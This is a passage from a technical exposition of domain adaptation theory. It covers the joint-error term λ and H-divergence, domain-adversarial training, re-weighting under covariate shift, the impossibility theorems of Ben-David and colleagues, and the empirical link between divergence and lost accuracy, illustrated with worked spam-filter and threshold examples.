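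That still leaves accuracy well above guessing, and the collections probably differ in content too. Liu and He found that features learned by identifying the collection helped somewhat with recognising objects. Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the difference in content is small, because when they grouped the images by content, without using the collection labels, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. This is weak evidence, since the groups could be subjects such as animals and buildings, which the collections could contain in different proportions. Their experiments do clearly show the effect of richness. On features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, a linear classifier identified the collection with 67% accuracy. Retraining the last stage of the model as well raised the accuracy to 86%.

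Traces left by resizing would not change whether a picture shows a cat, but they count in full towards the divergence. A class of classifiers rich enough to detect these traces can also contain classifiers that use them to label pictures, and the theorem has to cover those too. A developer can get a lower divergence estimate by choosing a smaller class. For example, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) runs its tests on the features a network computes just before its final classification layer, and a linear domain classifier on such features is far more limited than a whole network.

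A smaller H can give a lower divergence estimate, but it can also raise λ and never lower it. In the extreme case, H contains only constant classifiers. If half the mail in each domain is spam, each of these classifiers is wrong half the time in both domains, so λ = 1 and the bound is vacuous.

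## The joint-error term and why unlabelled data cannot reveal it

The remaining term of the bound, λ, measures how well a single classifier in H can perform on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues use it as their measure of adaptability, because if even the best such classifier, h*, does badly, a learner cannot expect to find a good target classifier by minimising source error.

λ limits the target error from below as well as from above. By definition, the two errors of every classifier in H add up to at least λ. Together with Theorem 2 this gives

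λ − ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

If λ is 0.3, a filter with a source error of 0.02 has a target error of at least 0.28, however similar the two input distributions are. Even algorithms that certify a classifier on new data cannot avoid an error of order λ. The target can still be easy when λ is large. H may contain an excellent filter for the new user's mail, but that filter will do badly on the source, and source labels alone give a learner no basis for choosing it.

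### Why estimating λ takes target labels

Suppose that source and target inputs are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, H is the class of thresholds, and h_0.5 labels every source input correctly. The correct target labels could match h_0.5 on every input or differ from it on every input. λ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, because in the second case every threshold's source and target errors add up to 1.

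A provider with labelled source mail and unlabelled target mail would see the same data in both worlds. Any estimate of λ computed from those data is therefore the same in both, and it is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Collecting more unlabelled mail doesn't help. If the labels are reversed on only a tenth of the target inputs, λ is 0.1, and the provider's data are still the same.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they applied their theory to product reviews. Estimating λ would require estimating the target error of h* separately from the source data, and anyone with enough target labels to do that accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. The researchers left λ out of their calculation because, based on their knowledge of the task, they considered it negligible. A classifier that gives positive words a high positive weight and negative words a high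 negative weight should work for both books and kitchenware.

Most later work makes the same assumption, often with less support. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, describe λ as a term that researchers "typically assume to be small". *Euclid's Gift* drops λ on the grounds that, as models and data grow, some classifier will probably make almost no errors on either geometry tasks or spatial reasoning. That is a forecast about future models, but the bound has to hold for the class of models in use now. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace λ with a limit on how far the target's labelling may differ from the source's. They state that this is a modelling condition, which nobody can verify from unlabelled target data.

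### The difference between labelling rules as an alternative

Theorem 1 has no λ. Its last term is the average difference between the two labelling rules, which does not depend on H. Zhao and colleagues proposed combining that term with a divergence that does depend on H. For classifiers that return 0 or 1, and with the factor of 2 restored, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| }

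They considered λ usually intractable to compute, and too pessimistic because it includes errors from both domains. The new term is also easier to interpret. E_S|f_S − f_T| is the error that the target's rule would make on the source, and it is 0 under covariate shift.

But the inequality can fail when the labelling rules lie outside H. Suppose all source mail is legitimate, all target mail is spam, and one rule labels both correctly. If H contains only the two constant classifiers, the divergence and the difference between the rules are both 0. The classifier that always predicts "legitimate" has a source error of 0, so the inequality bounds its target error at 0, but its actual target error is 1. Theorem 2 gives the correct bound of 1, because each constant classifier mislabels all the mail in one domain, which makes λ equal to 1.

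The proof by Zhao and colleagues measures how the disagreement between h and a labelling rule changes from source to target, and ½d limits that change only if the rule belongs to H. But if the target's rule belongs to H, it is a candidate for h*. Its target error is 0 and its source error is E_S|f_S − f_T|, so λ is at most E_S|f_S − f_T|. The same argument with the source's rule shows that λ is also at most E_T|f_S − f_T|. Theorem 2 is therefore at least as tight as the alternative wherever the proof applies. A provider without target labels cannot estimate the alternative term either.

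### The trade in choosing H

A richer H can lower λ but raise the divergence, and an example shows how the two effects balance. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and target inputs are uniformly distributed over the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth of ten equal cells in that range. In both domains the correct label is 1 below 0.5 and between 0.84 and 0.85, and 0 everywhere else.

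| Class H | λ | ½d | λ + ½d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Thresholds | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Unions of up to two intervals | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All classifiers | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The best threshold, h_0.5, is wrong only on the short stretch, which contains 1% of source inputs and 2% of target inputs. Two thresholds disagree on a single interval, and no interval's share of inputs differs by more than 0.1 between the domains. Two members of the third class can disagree on four separate intervals, such as four of the five target cells, which contain 80% of target inputs and 40% of source inputs. Thresholds give by far the best guarantee here, even though no threshold is the correct rule.

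The provider could estimate the ½d column from unlabelled mail but has no way to estimate the λ column. If it chose the class by divergence alone, it would pick the constants, which have the worst total.

### How a change of representation changes λ

So far the inputs have stayed fixed, but a neural network computes its own features, and a developer can train it to compute features on which the two domains look alike. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) derives such a method directly from the bound. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, which go to both a label predictor and a domain classifier. Training adjusts the label predictor to fit the source labels, the domain classifier to separate the domains, and the feature extractor to make the label predictor more accurate and the domain classifier less accurate.

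Adding a gradient reversal layer makes this possible with ordinary training software. The layer passes features to the domain classifier unchanged, but multiplies the gradient sent back to the feature extractor by a negative number. The update that improves the domain classifier therefore also pushes the feature extractor towards features that make the domains harder to separate. This method, called **domain-adversarial training**, uses no target labels, and a network trained this way is called a DANN.

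Training of this kind is meant to lower two terms of the bound, the source error and the divergence. Ganin and colleagues pointed out that the target error can be low only if the joint error λ is also low. But λ changes during training. A classifier that works on features g(x) must give the same label to any two inputs with the same features, so features that discard information can raise λ. They can also lower it, since a linear classifier may do well on good features and badly on raw pixels. Sicilia and colleagues note that nobody knows how much λ rises in practice when the original input can't be recovered from the features, and they assume that it stays small.

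Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which it rises as far as possible. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 0, and their correct label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, and their correct label is 1 below 3/2. The classifier that returns 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right about every input in both domains. If H is the class of intervals, λ is therefore 0. (The difference between the labelling rules, as Zhao and colleagues write them, is ½, because the source's rule would label every target input 1. No source input lies in that range, so the difference has no bearing on either domain.)

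Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence is 0 for any H. But the correct label is now 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. A classifier's answer for any given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two errors always add up to 1.

A different map would have matched the labels as well as the distributions. It adds 1 to each source input, as before, but replaces each target input x with 2 − x, which reverses the order of the target inputs.

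| Features | ½d | λ | Target error of an interval classifier with no source errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1 | 0 | Between 0 and ½ |
| Target shifted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, so shifting the target doesn't improve the guarantee. It only moves the whole bound from a term the developer can estimate to one the developer can't. A developer without target labels couldn't tell the last two rows apart, because in both the features have the same distribution and the same classifier fits the source perfectly. Domain-adversarial training therefore has no basis for preferring the map that succeeds over the one that fails. Johansson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 paper, which, according to Redko and colleagues, attributes such failures to the unobserved joint error and to features from which the input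 cannot be recovered. Impossibility theorems from 2010 extend this kind of example to learning algorithms in general.

### When the share of positive labels differs

Matching the features does particular harm when the domains contain different shares of each label. If half of source mail and 90% of target mail is spam, features with the same distribution in both domains force every filter to flag the same share of each. Zhao and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the joint error of any method that learns such features:

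ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features) )²

Here d_JS is the **Jensen–Shannon distance** between the source and target distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The bound applies when the source and target label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions.

1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the true labels of the two domains is at most the sum of three distances: from true to predicted labels in the source, from predicted labels in the source to predicted labels in the target, and from predicted to true labels in the target.
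2. The classifier computes its predictions from the features alone, and processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The middle distance is therefore at most d_JS(features).
3. In each domain, the distance between true and predicted labels is at most the square root of the error. Hence √ε_S + √ε_T ≥ d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features).
4. For any two errors, (√ε_S + √ε_T)² is at most 2(ε_S + ε_T). Squaring both sides of step 3 and dividing by 2 gives the result.

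For the mail example, let η(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), the entropy of a label that is positive with probability p. The squared distance between labels with positive shares of 50% and 90% is the entropy at the average share minus the average of the two entropies:

η(0.7) − ½(η(0.5) + η(0.9)) = 0.881 − ½(1 + 0.469) ≈ 0.147

With perfectly matched features, the joint error is at least half of that, about 0.073.

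The earlier comparison between the true and flagged shares of spam gives a much higher minimum error. Because the filter flags the same share of mail in the source and the target, its two errors must add up to at least the difference between the true shares. For true shares of 50% and 90%, the minimum is 0.4, over five times the Jensen–Shannon figure. A filter with a source error of 0.02 would be wrong on at least 38% of target mail. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) uses the same argument for classifiers that must give positive answers equally often to two groups of people.

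The joint error can be large even when both lower bounds are 0. In the interval example, half the inputs in each domain are positive, so both formulas give 0, but the true joint error is 1. Even when the label shares are equal, training can still match the source's positives with the target's negatives.

### What happened when researchers aligned real features

Zhao and colleagues tested domain-adversarial training on three sets of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which differ in how often each digit occurs. They reduced all images to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels and trained the same small network on four source-target pairs. In each case, accuracy on the target rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

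Their lower bound would lead us to expect this pattern, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A network that matched some digits with the wrong ones would show the same decline even if the frequencies were equal. Either way, a developer without target labels would see only the rising source accuracy and would not know when to stop.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Adversarial Training*, could measure λ because their target images had labels. The task was to recognise objects in real images after training on synthetic ones. For each method, they trained a new classifier on the learned features, using labels from both domains. The classifier's combined error was substantially higher with features from domain-adversarial training than with features from ResNet-50, a standard image network used without adaptation. The same was true of a second adversarial method. Chen,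 Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, also found that features became less useful for telling categories apart as they became more transferable.

Domain-adversarial training still improved accuracy despite the higher λ. On Office-31, a collection of 4,652 images of everyday objects from three sources, Liu and colleagues report that it raised average target accuracy from 76.1% to 82.7%. The gain was largest where the unadapted network did badly. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 82.6% in the transfer from Amazon product photos to webcam pictures, but stayed at 99.3% from webcam pictures to those of a better camera. This is consistent with the bound because λ describes the best possible joint classifier, and a network trained only on the source may do much worse than that. Alignment can narrow this gap even if it also makes the best possible classifier worse.

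Recent results are similarly mixed. *MASH-Bench* (2026) trains models on one data source to classify the risk level of mass shootings, then tests them on another source in which most feature values are "Unknown". Of the adaptation methods tested, only domain-adversarial training detected any of the highest-risk incidents in the new source, and it missed more than half of them (recall 0.47). *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) repeats the warning that removing domain-specific information can distort features that the classifier needs. Zhao adds, in the 2026 book on deep learning theory, that making two input distributions look alike cannot create label information that the source lacks.

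Several newer methods therefore try to match features category by category. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025), on counting objects in images, divides each image into regions by condition and aligns only corresponding regions. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation*, compare predictions as well as features and give less weight to target inputs on which the model is unsure. Both methods have to use the model's own guesses in place of target labels, which works when most guesses are initially right. In the interval example with the target shifted, every guess would be wrong, and if the model were confident, training on those guesses would reinforce the mismatch.

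"Invariant" has another meaning in research on causal invariance, where it describes a set of features whose relationship to the label is the same in both domains, even if the features themselves change in frequency. This is closer to what λ requires. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, observe that on realistic benchmarks, plain training on source data still often outperforms methods based on causal invariance. The available source data usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and a model restricted to those features may predict poorly.

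A few target labels can help to choose among models trained on the source. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues consider several such models, each using a different set of possibly invariant features. If the best model's target error is lower than the others' by at least Δ, the number of target labels needed to exploit this gap grows in proportion to 1/Δ, provided source data are plentiful and the inputs have not shifted too far. They prove that no algorithm can reliably do so with substantially fewer labels.

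### What target labels buy

Measuring the target error of one finished classifier is cheap by comparison with everything above. Draw n inputs at random from the target, have someone label them, and count the classifier's mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error differs from the true target error by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires

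n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

A margin of 0.02 requires about 4,600 labels. This number doesn't depend on the number of features, the divergence, λ or H. By contrast, a guaranteed estimate of the divergence for linear classifiers on 1,600 features requires tens of millions of unlabelled inputs and still leaves λ unknown.

The calculation requires the developer to fix the classifier before looking at the labels, and the labelled inputs to be a random sample of the target. For a mail provider, the second condition is harder to meet. About 740 labelled messages from one inbox measure the filter's error for that user only. The same number drawn across all users measures the average error, which may be low even if the filter fails for some users. Only the users could supply the labels.

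The same labels give an upper bound on λ, since λ is at most ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) for the classifier just measured. Showing that λ is large is harder, because it means showing that no classifier in H has a small combined error. This again requires a large sample, whose size depends on the VC dimension of H. A developer with target labels has little reason to estimate λ, because the target error is the quantity of interest and takes fewer labels to measure.

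Target labels can also go into training. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that minimises a weighted average of the two empirical errors, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. Suppose there are m_T labelled target examples and m_S labelled source examples. Theorem 3 of the 2010 article limits how far the resulting classifier's target error can exceed that of the best classifier in H. Without constants and logarithms, the limit is twice

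√V · √( α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S ) + (1 − α)·A

where V is the VC dimension and A is ½d plus λ plus the sampling correction for the divergence. The first part is the error from having few examples, and the second is the penalty for using examples from the wrong domain. Setting α to 1 removes the penalty and leaves an ordinary bound for learning from target data alone.

With unlimited source data, the expression reduces to α√(V/m_T) + (1 − α)A, which is lowest at either α = 0 or α = 1. When m_T exceeds V/A², √(V/m_T) is less than A, and the bound is lowest at α = 1, where the learner ignores the source data. Ben-David and colleagues used V = 1,601 and A = 0.715 to approximate their product reviews, which gives a threshold of about 3,130 target labels.

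With fewer target labels, the best weight lies in between. For 1,000 target and 5,000 source examples, the formula gives the target examples a weight of α ≈ 0.39, more than twice their one-sixth share of the data. In the experiments on product reviews, the weight that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave a low measured error in every comparison.

The switch point depends on λ, because A includes it. The figure of 3,130 labels is based on a negligible λ. If λ were 0.285, A would be 1 and the switch would come at about 1,600 labels. A developer who wrongly assumes a small λ will keep relying on source data for too long.

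The abrupt switch also comes partly from this bound. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar consider the simpler case of estimating an average in the target, such as the share of spam, from labelled samples of both domains. They minimise the worst-case squared error, given that the two true averages differ by at most Δ. When the source sample is very large, the best weight on the target is Δ²/(v_T + Δ²), where v_T is the variance of the target sample's average. If Δ is 0.1 and about half the mail is spam, the target gets a weight of 0.5 with 25 target labels, 0.8 with 100 and 0.99 with 2,500. The source's weight shrinks steadily but never reaches zero. Like A, Δ is an assumption about the target that we cannot check with unlabelled data.

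## Why the same divergence can go with success or failure

By Theorem 2, a small source error, a small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient for a small target error. If the divergence and λ are already small, a learner only needs to minimise its source error, which is why Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, described such results as indicating when domain adaptation is not needed.

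The target error can be small even when one of the terms in the bound is large. A large λ guarantees errors in at least one domain, as the previous section showed, but a large divergence doesn't guarantee errors in either. In the two-sided form of the bound, |ε_T − ε_S| ≤ ½d + λ, a larger d only widens the range in which the target error may lie.

Suppose the learner has chosen h, and its disagreement with another classifier h′ in H rises by the full ½d from source to target. If h′ is the correct rule in both domains, then λ = 0 and the target error of h is exactly ε_S(h) + ½d. If h is the correct rule instead, its target error is 0, even though the inputs and d are the same.

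Labelled source data could still help to tell these two cases apart, since the source error of h may differ between them. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* contains examples in which the source error does not differ either.

### Three constructions on a line

Ben-David and colleagues use threshold functions throughout, where h_t returns 1 for inputs below t. The values below use the definitions given earlier, but the published values sometimes omit the factor of 2.

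In the interleaved construction, 200 evenly spaced points alternate between the target and source domains, starting with a target point. All points within a domain are equally probable. The 100 target points have label 1 and the 100 source points have label 0. Because the points alternate, any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so ½d = 1/100.

A threshold to the left of every source point has a source error of 0. At most one target point lies below it, so its target error is at least 0.99. More generally, a threshold with k source points below it has a source error of k/100. At most k + 1 target points lie below it, so its target error is at least (99 − k)/100. The sum of the two errors is never less than 0.99, so λ is 0.99.

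The other two constructions use the same source inputs, target inputs and source labels. Source inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and their correct label is 1 except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is 0. The best threshold for the source is h_0.85, which is wrong only above 0.95, on 5% of source inputs. Target inputs are uniformly distributed between 0.95 and 1. That interval contains 5% of source inputs and all target inputs, so ½d = 0.95.

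With matching labels, the correct target label is 1, as it is for source inputs in the same stretch. The learned classifier h_0.85 returns 0 there, so it is wrong about every target input. The threshold h_1 would be right about all of them and wrong about 10% of source inputs, so λ = 0.10. With flipped labels, the correct target label is 0, so h_0.85 is right about every target input, and λ = 0.05.

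| Construction | ε_S | ½d | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved points | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | At least 0.99 |
| Matching labels | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Flipped labels | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0 |

The bound holds in all three cases but is vacuous, and the divergence does not predict the outcome. At a divergence of 0.01 the classifier fails almost completely, and at 0.95 it can get everything wrong or everything right.

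The classifier succeeds with flipped labels by luck, because it is wrong about that stretch in the source and the target labels happen to match its predictions there. But a classifier can also succeed at a large divergence without luck. If h_0.5 were the correct rule in both domains and the learner found it, the target error would be 0, even though ½d would still be 0.95 for these inputs.

### Why inputs alone cannot settle the target error

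A learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Neither distribution depends on whether the target labels match or are flipped, so any quantity computed from these data is the same in both cases, including the divergence, the accuracy of a domain classifier, the average novelty score of the target inputs and the classifier's own confidence in its answers. An estimate of the target error based on such quantities must be off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases, and more data of the same kind would not improve it.

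The same reasoning showed earlier that a developer cannot determine λ from unlabelled data. In both of the new examples, λ is at most 0.10, so even a developer who knew that λ was small could not tell complete failure from complete success.

Suppose a spam filter is trained on a public collection of email in which 5% of the messages are newsletters, then used on an inbox that contains only newsletters. The people who labelled the collection marked newsletters as spam, but the filter lets them through because any threshold that caught them would also misclassify a larger group of legitimate messages. The filter is therefore wrong about the whole inbox if the user agrees that newsletters are spam, and right about all of it if the user signed up for them. The divergence between the collection and the inbox is the same in both cases because the messages are the same.

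Statisticians call this a problem of identification, which is the question of whether observable data determine the value of a quantity. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) proves that the data determine the target error under covariate shift and several further assumptions, but notes that covariate shift cannot be tested directly from the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about prediction sets, which list several possible labels and should include the correct one with a stated probability. Without target labels, a valid and efficient guarantee for every category requires some restriction on how the target's inputs relate to its labels.

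### How re-weighting can help or harm

The most common way to use the covariate shift assumption is to re-weight the source data. The **density ratio** w(x) is how many times more probable an input x is in the target than in the source. If the labelling rule is the same in both domains and every target input can also occur in the source, then

ε_T(h) = E_S[ w(x) · 1{h is wrong about x} ]

where the expression in braces counts 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A learner can therefore estimate the target error from source labels, by giving more weight to mistakes on inputs that are common in the target. Take the earlier example in which source inputs range from 0 to 1, target inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the learner chose h_0.45 when h_0.5 was correct. The density ratio is 5 wherever the classifier is wrong, so a source error of 5% becomes a target error of 25%, which is exactly right.

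In practice the density ratio is unknown. A method by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh avoids estimating it directly. It weights the source examples to minimize their H∆H-divergence from the target sample, then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the weighted examples.

In the constructions with ½d = 0.95, the ratio is 20 between 0.95 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, so only the source examples in that interval count after re-weighting. All of them have label 1, so the learner moves its threshold from 0.85 to nearly 1. With large samples, the results are as follows:

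| Target labels | Target error without re-weighting | Target error with re-weighting | λ after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Re-weighting reduces the divergence to 0 in both cases. This solves the problem when the labels match, but when they are flipped it turns a perfect classifier into one that is always wrong. The last column gives the joint error, λ, between the re-weighted source and the target. As with the matched features in the previous section, removing the divergence can raise λ. Ben-David and colleagues concluded that re-weighting "cannot be trusted" in this setting, since the learner's data don't show which case applies.

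The flipped labels violate covariate shift, which re-weighting assumes, because source inputs above 0.95 have label 1 and target inputs there have label 0. A defender of re-weighting could therefore object to the example. The proofs of the impossibility theorems address this objection by combining the constructions.

### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David and colleagues call a condition sufficient for domain adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains that meets it. To succeed, the learner must, with high probability, reach a target error within any chosen margin of the lowest in H, given enough labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. A small divergence and a small λ are sufficient together. The lowest source error in H is at most λ, so a learner that minimises source error has a target error of at most 2λ + ½d, apart from sampling error. The two theorems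 show that covariate shift can't replace either condition.

The theorem on divergence shows that covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee a low target error. However small λ has to be, there are a source domain and a distribution of target inputs on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule meets both conditions but leaves the learner with a target error of at least ½, with probability at least ½. The theorem applies to thresholds, linear classifiers and other classes that behave like thresholds on some part of the input space.

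The proof for thresholds runs as follows.

1. Start from the construction with ½d = 0.95, but place interleaved points in the stretch from 0.95 to 1. Source inputs in that stretch fall only on the odd-numbered points, with label 1, and target inputs fall only on the even-numbered points.
2. Consider two rules, g and g′, that both agree with the source labels on every source input. Rule g gives all target points the label 1, and g′ gives them all the label 0. No input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds under either rule. The joint error is 0.10 under g and 0.05 under g′, and shrinking the stretches makes both as small as required.
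3. The learner's data have the same distribution under both rules. Whatever classifier it returns, its answer for each target point is wrong under exactly one of them. Its two possible target errors therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.
4. Sort all the data sets the learner might receive into those that lead to an error of at least ½ under g and those that don't. The latter all lead to an error of more than ½ under g′. One of these groups has a probability of at least ½, and the corresponding rule is the one on which the learner fails. ∎

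The theorem on λ shows that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either. Its proof interleaves n source points and n target points along the whole line. The source labels are all 0, and the target labels are either all 1 or all 0. In both cases ½d is 1/n, but λ is 1 − 1/n when the target labels are all 1 and 0 when they are all 0. Steps 3 and 4 then apply unchanged. The theorem holds for any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs, which includes every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite input space.

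Both theorems apply to every algorithm that lacks target labels, including those that re-weight examples, align features or make random choices. Larger samples don't help, because even a learner that had seen every point would still have no target labels.

The proofs rely on domains with no inputs in common, which researchers who assume covariate shift often rule out by requiring that every target input can occur in the source. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving the missing points a tiny probability in the source meets this requirement. If all the target points together have a source probability of one in a million, a source sample of 4,000 has only a 0.4% chance of including any of them. A far larger sample would probably include some, but an even smaller probability would make that unlikely again.

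The covariate shift assumption constrains only the labels of inputs that occur in both domains. When inputs are as varied as messages or pictures, the same one rarely appears in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels fits the assumption. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes the assumption as plausible for X-rays taken with similar but different equipment, because doctors would probably give the same patient the same diagnosis. It adds that guarantees also require either overlapping inputs or a labelling rule of known form.

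### Necessary for a guarantee, not for success

Ben-David and colleagues present their theorems as showing the "necessity" of a small divergence and a small λ. Both are necessary for a guarantee that covers every pair of domains meeting the stated conditions, but a particular classifier can succeed without a small divergence, as h_0.85 does when the labels are flipped. So if a developer measures a large divergence, the bound provides no guarantee, but it also provides no evidence that the classifier will fail.

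One objection to the theorems is that real labelling rules are not adversarial. The proofs use a rule chosen after the learner is known, and they rely on neighbouring points having opposite labels. The developer of a spam filter, however, usually has reason to think that a message very similar to known spam is also spam.

In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) take up this reply by averaging over plausible tasks instead of guarding against the worst one. Their learner starts with the probability of each combination of source inputs, target inputs and labelling rule. They assume covariate shift and prove that the best learner gives each target input its most probable label given the data. For the rules g and g′ above, if g is nine times as likely as g′, the learner should answer 1 for every target point. Its average error is then 10%, but in one case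 out of ten it gets every target point wrong.

The same divergence can go with an average target error of zero or 25%, as one example shows. Inputs lie on a circle, and the correct rule divides the circle with a line through its centre, tilted by up to 45 degrees from the vertical, with all tilts equally likely. The line always crosses the circle in its top and bottom quarters. If those quarters are the source and the left and right quarters are the target, the learner can label every target input correctly, because all the possible rules agree there. If the source and target are swapped, the learner can't infer anything about the tilt from the source labels, and even the best learner has an average error of 25%. The divergence d is the same in both cases because exchanging S and T doesn't change it.

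In another example, the divergence is at its maximum, but the best learner makes no errors. The source inputs lie on a vertical segment centred on the origin, and the target inputs lie on a second vertical segment to its right, at an unknown height. The boundary between the labels always runs from the origin through the midpoint of the target segment. The learner can therefore locate the boundary from the unlabelled target inputs and use the source labels to determine which side is labelled 1.

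The learner succeeds there because it knows in advance how the target's inputs are linked to its labels. Unlabelled data can't confirm that such a link exists, so the averages are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often can't specify these probabilities precisely, but expect that some can, for example when both domains follow related statistical models.

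### What stronger assumptions achieve

Other researchers kept the worst-case approach but ruled out some of the adversary's options. One way is to limit the density ratio. If covariate shift holds and no input is more than W times as probable in the target as in the source, then

ε_T(h) ≤ W · ε_S(h)

because the set of inputs on which h is wrong can become at most W times as probable. This inequality, which Ben-David gives in a slightly different form, involves neither d nor λ. For h_0.45 in the example above it gives 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is exactly the target error, whereas Theorem 2 gives 0.05 + 0.80 + 0 = 0.85. If H contains a classifier with no source errors, a learner can make the right-hand side as small as it likes with source data alone. The inequality is of little use when the source error can't be made small. With W = 5 and a source error of 0.2, it is vacuous.

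Knowing instead that H contains a perfect classifier for the target helps much less. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved this under assumptions that seem to make the task trivial. Covariate shift holds, the density ratio is at most 2, and H contains only the two constant classifiers, one of which is right about every target input. A single target label would show which one. Without target labels, a learner that is to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a total of at least

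√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N )

source and target examples, where N is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is below ½. If ε and δ are both 0.1 and each message is described by 40 yes-or-no features, this comes to about 812,000 messages. With 200 such features, it is about 10³⁰.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose source inputs are drawn uniformly from N possible inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0 in no recognisable pattern. Target inputs are drawn uniformly from one of these halves. The learner can find out which half only if some input appears in both samples. With 40 features, 4,000 source messages and 2,500 target messages, the chance of this is about one in 110,000.

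Re-weighting with the true density ratio would solve this task, since the ratio is 2 on one half and 0 on the other. But the learner can't work out the ratio without the same matches. Ben-David warns that learning the ratio input by input may take unrealistically large target samples.

Matches become unnecessary if nearby inputs have the same label. Ben-David and Urner analysed an algorithm that divides the input space into small boxes, discards the source examples in any box without target inputs, and trains on the rest. As Redko and colleagues present it, the result assumes covariate shift, a limited density ratio on suitable regions, and a margin γ, so that target inputs within a distance γ of each other share a label. The number of labelled source examples needed then depends on the VC dimension of H much as it does in ordinary learning.

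The drawback is that the unlabelled target sample must be larger than the number of boxes. For features between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.1, there are 200 boxes with two features and 10¹⁵ with ten. Collecting more than 10¹⁵ inputs is impractical, even though unlabelled inputs are easy to collect in smaller numbers.

*Domain adaptation* (2012) proves that unlabelled target inputs can also be indispensable for learners that have to return a classifier from a fixed class. Suppose the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, 0 and 1 in both domains and are equally common in the source. The target contains 0 and only one of the other two, in equal shares. No linear classifier labels all three inputs correctly, but for either version of the target there is one that makes no errors. A learner without target inputs has to guess which version it faces, and if it guesses wrong, its target error is at least ½.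 A few unlabelled target inputs would show which version is the right one.

These guarantees all rely on some other assumption about the target's labels instead of a small divergence or a small λ. Ben-David considered it "unrealistically optimistic" to assume that real data fall into well-separated clusters with one label each. He preferred the weaker condition that the boundaries between labels pass through regions with few inputs. He still listed as an open question which assumptions make sense in practice.

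## How well measured divergence tracks lost accuracy

On real tasks, larger divergences might usually go with larger drops in accuracy, even though no theorem guarantees it. To test this, researchers train a model on one domain, measure its accuracy on other labeled domains, and compare each drop in accuracy with a divergence computed from the inputs alone.

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues compared measured divergence with error on Amazon reviews of apparel, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and discarded the rest. Each product type had 1,600 labelled reviews, and apparel was always the target. They estimated each source's divergence from apparel with a linear classifier trained to tell the two domains apart. Models trained on sources with higher divergence made more errors on apparel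 reviews.

The experiment had one target and four possible sources, so it could show a trend across at most four points. It also relied on λ being negligible. The calculated values did not estimate the error itself. For books and DVDs, the divergence term alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss.

### Correlations across language tasks

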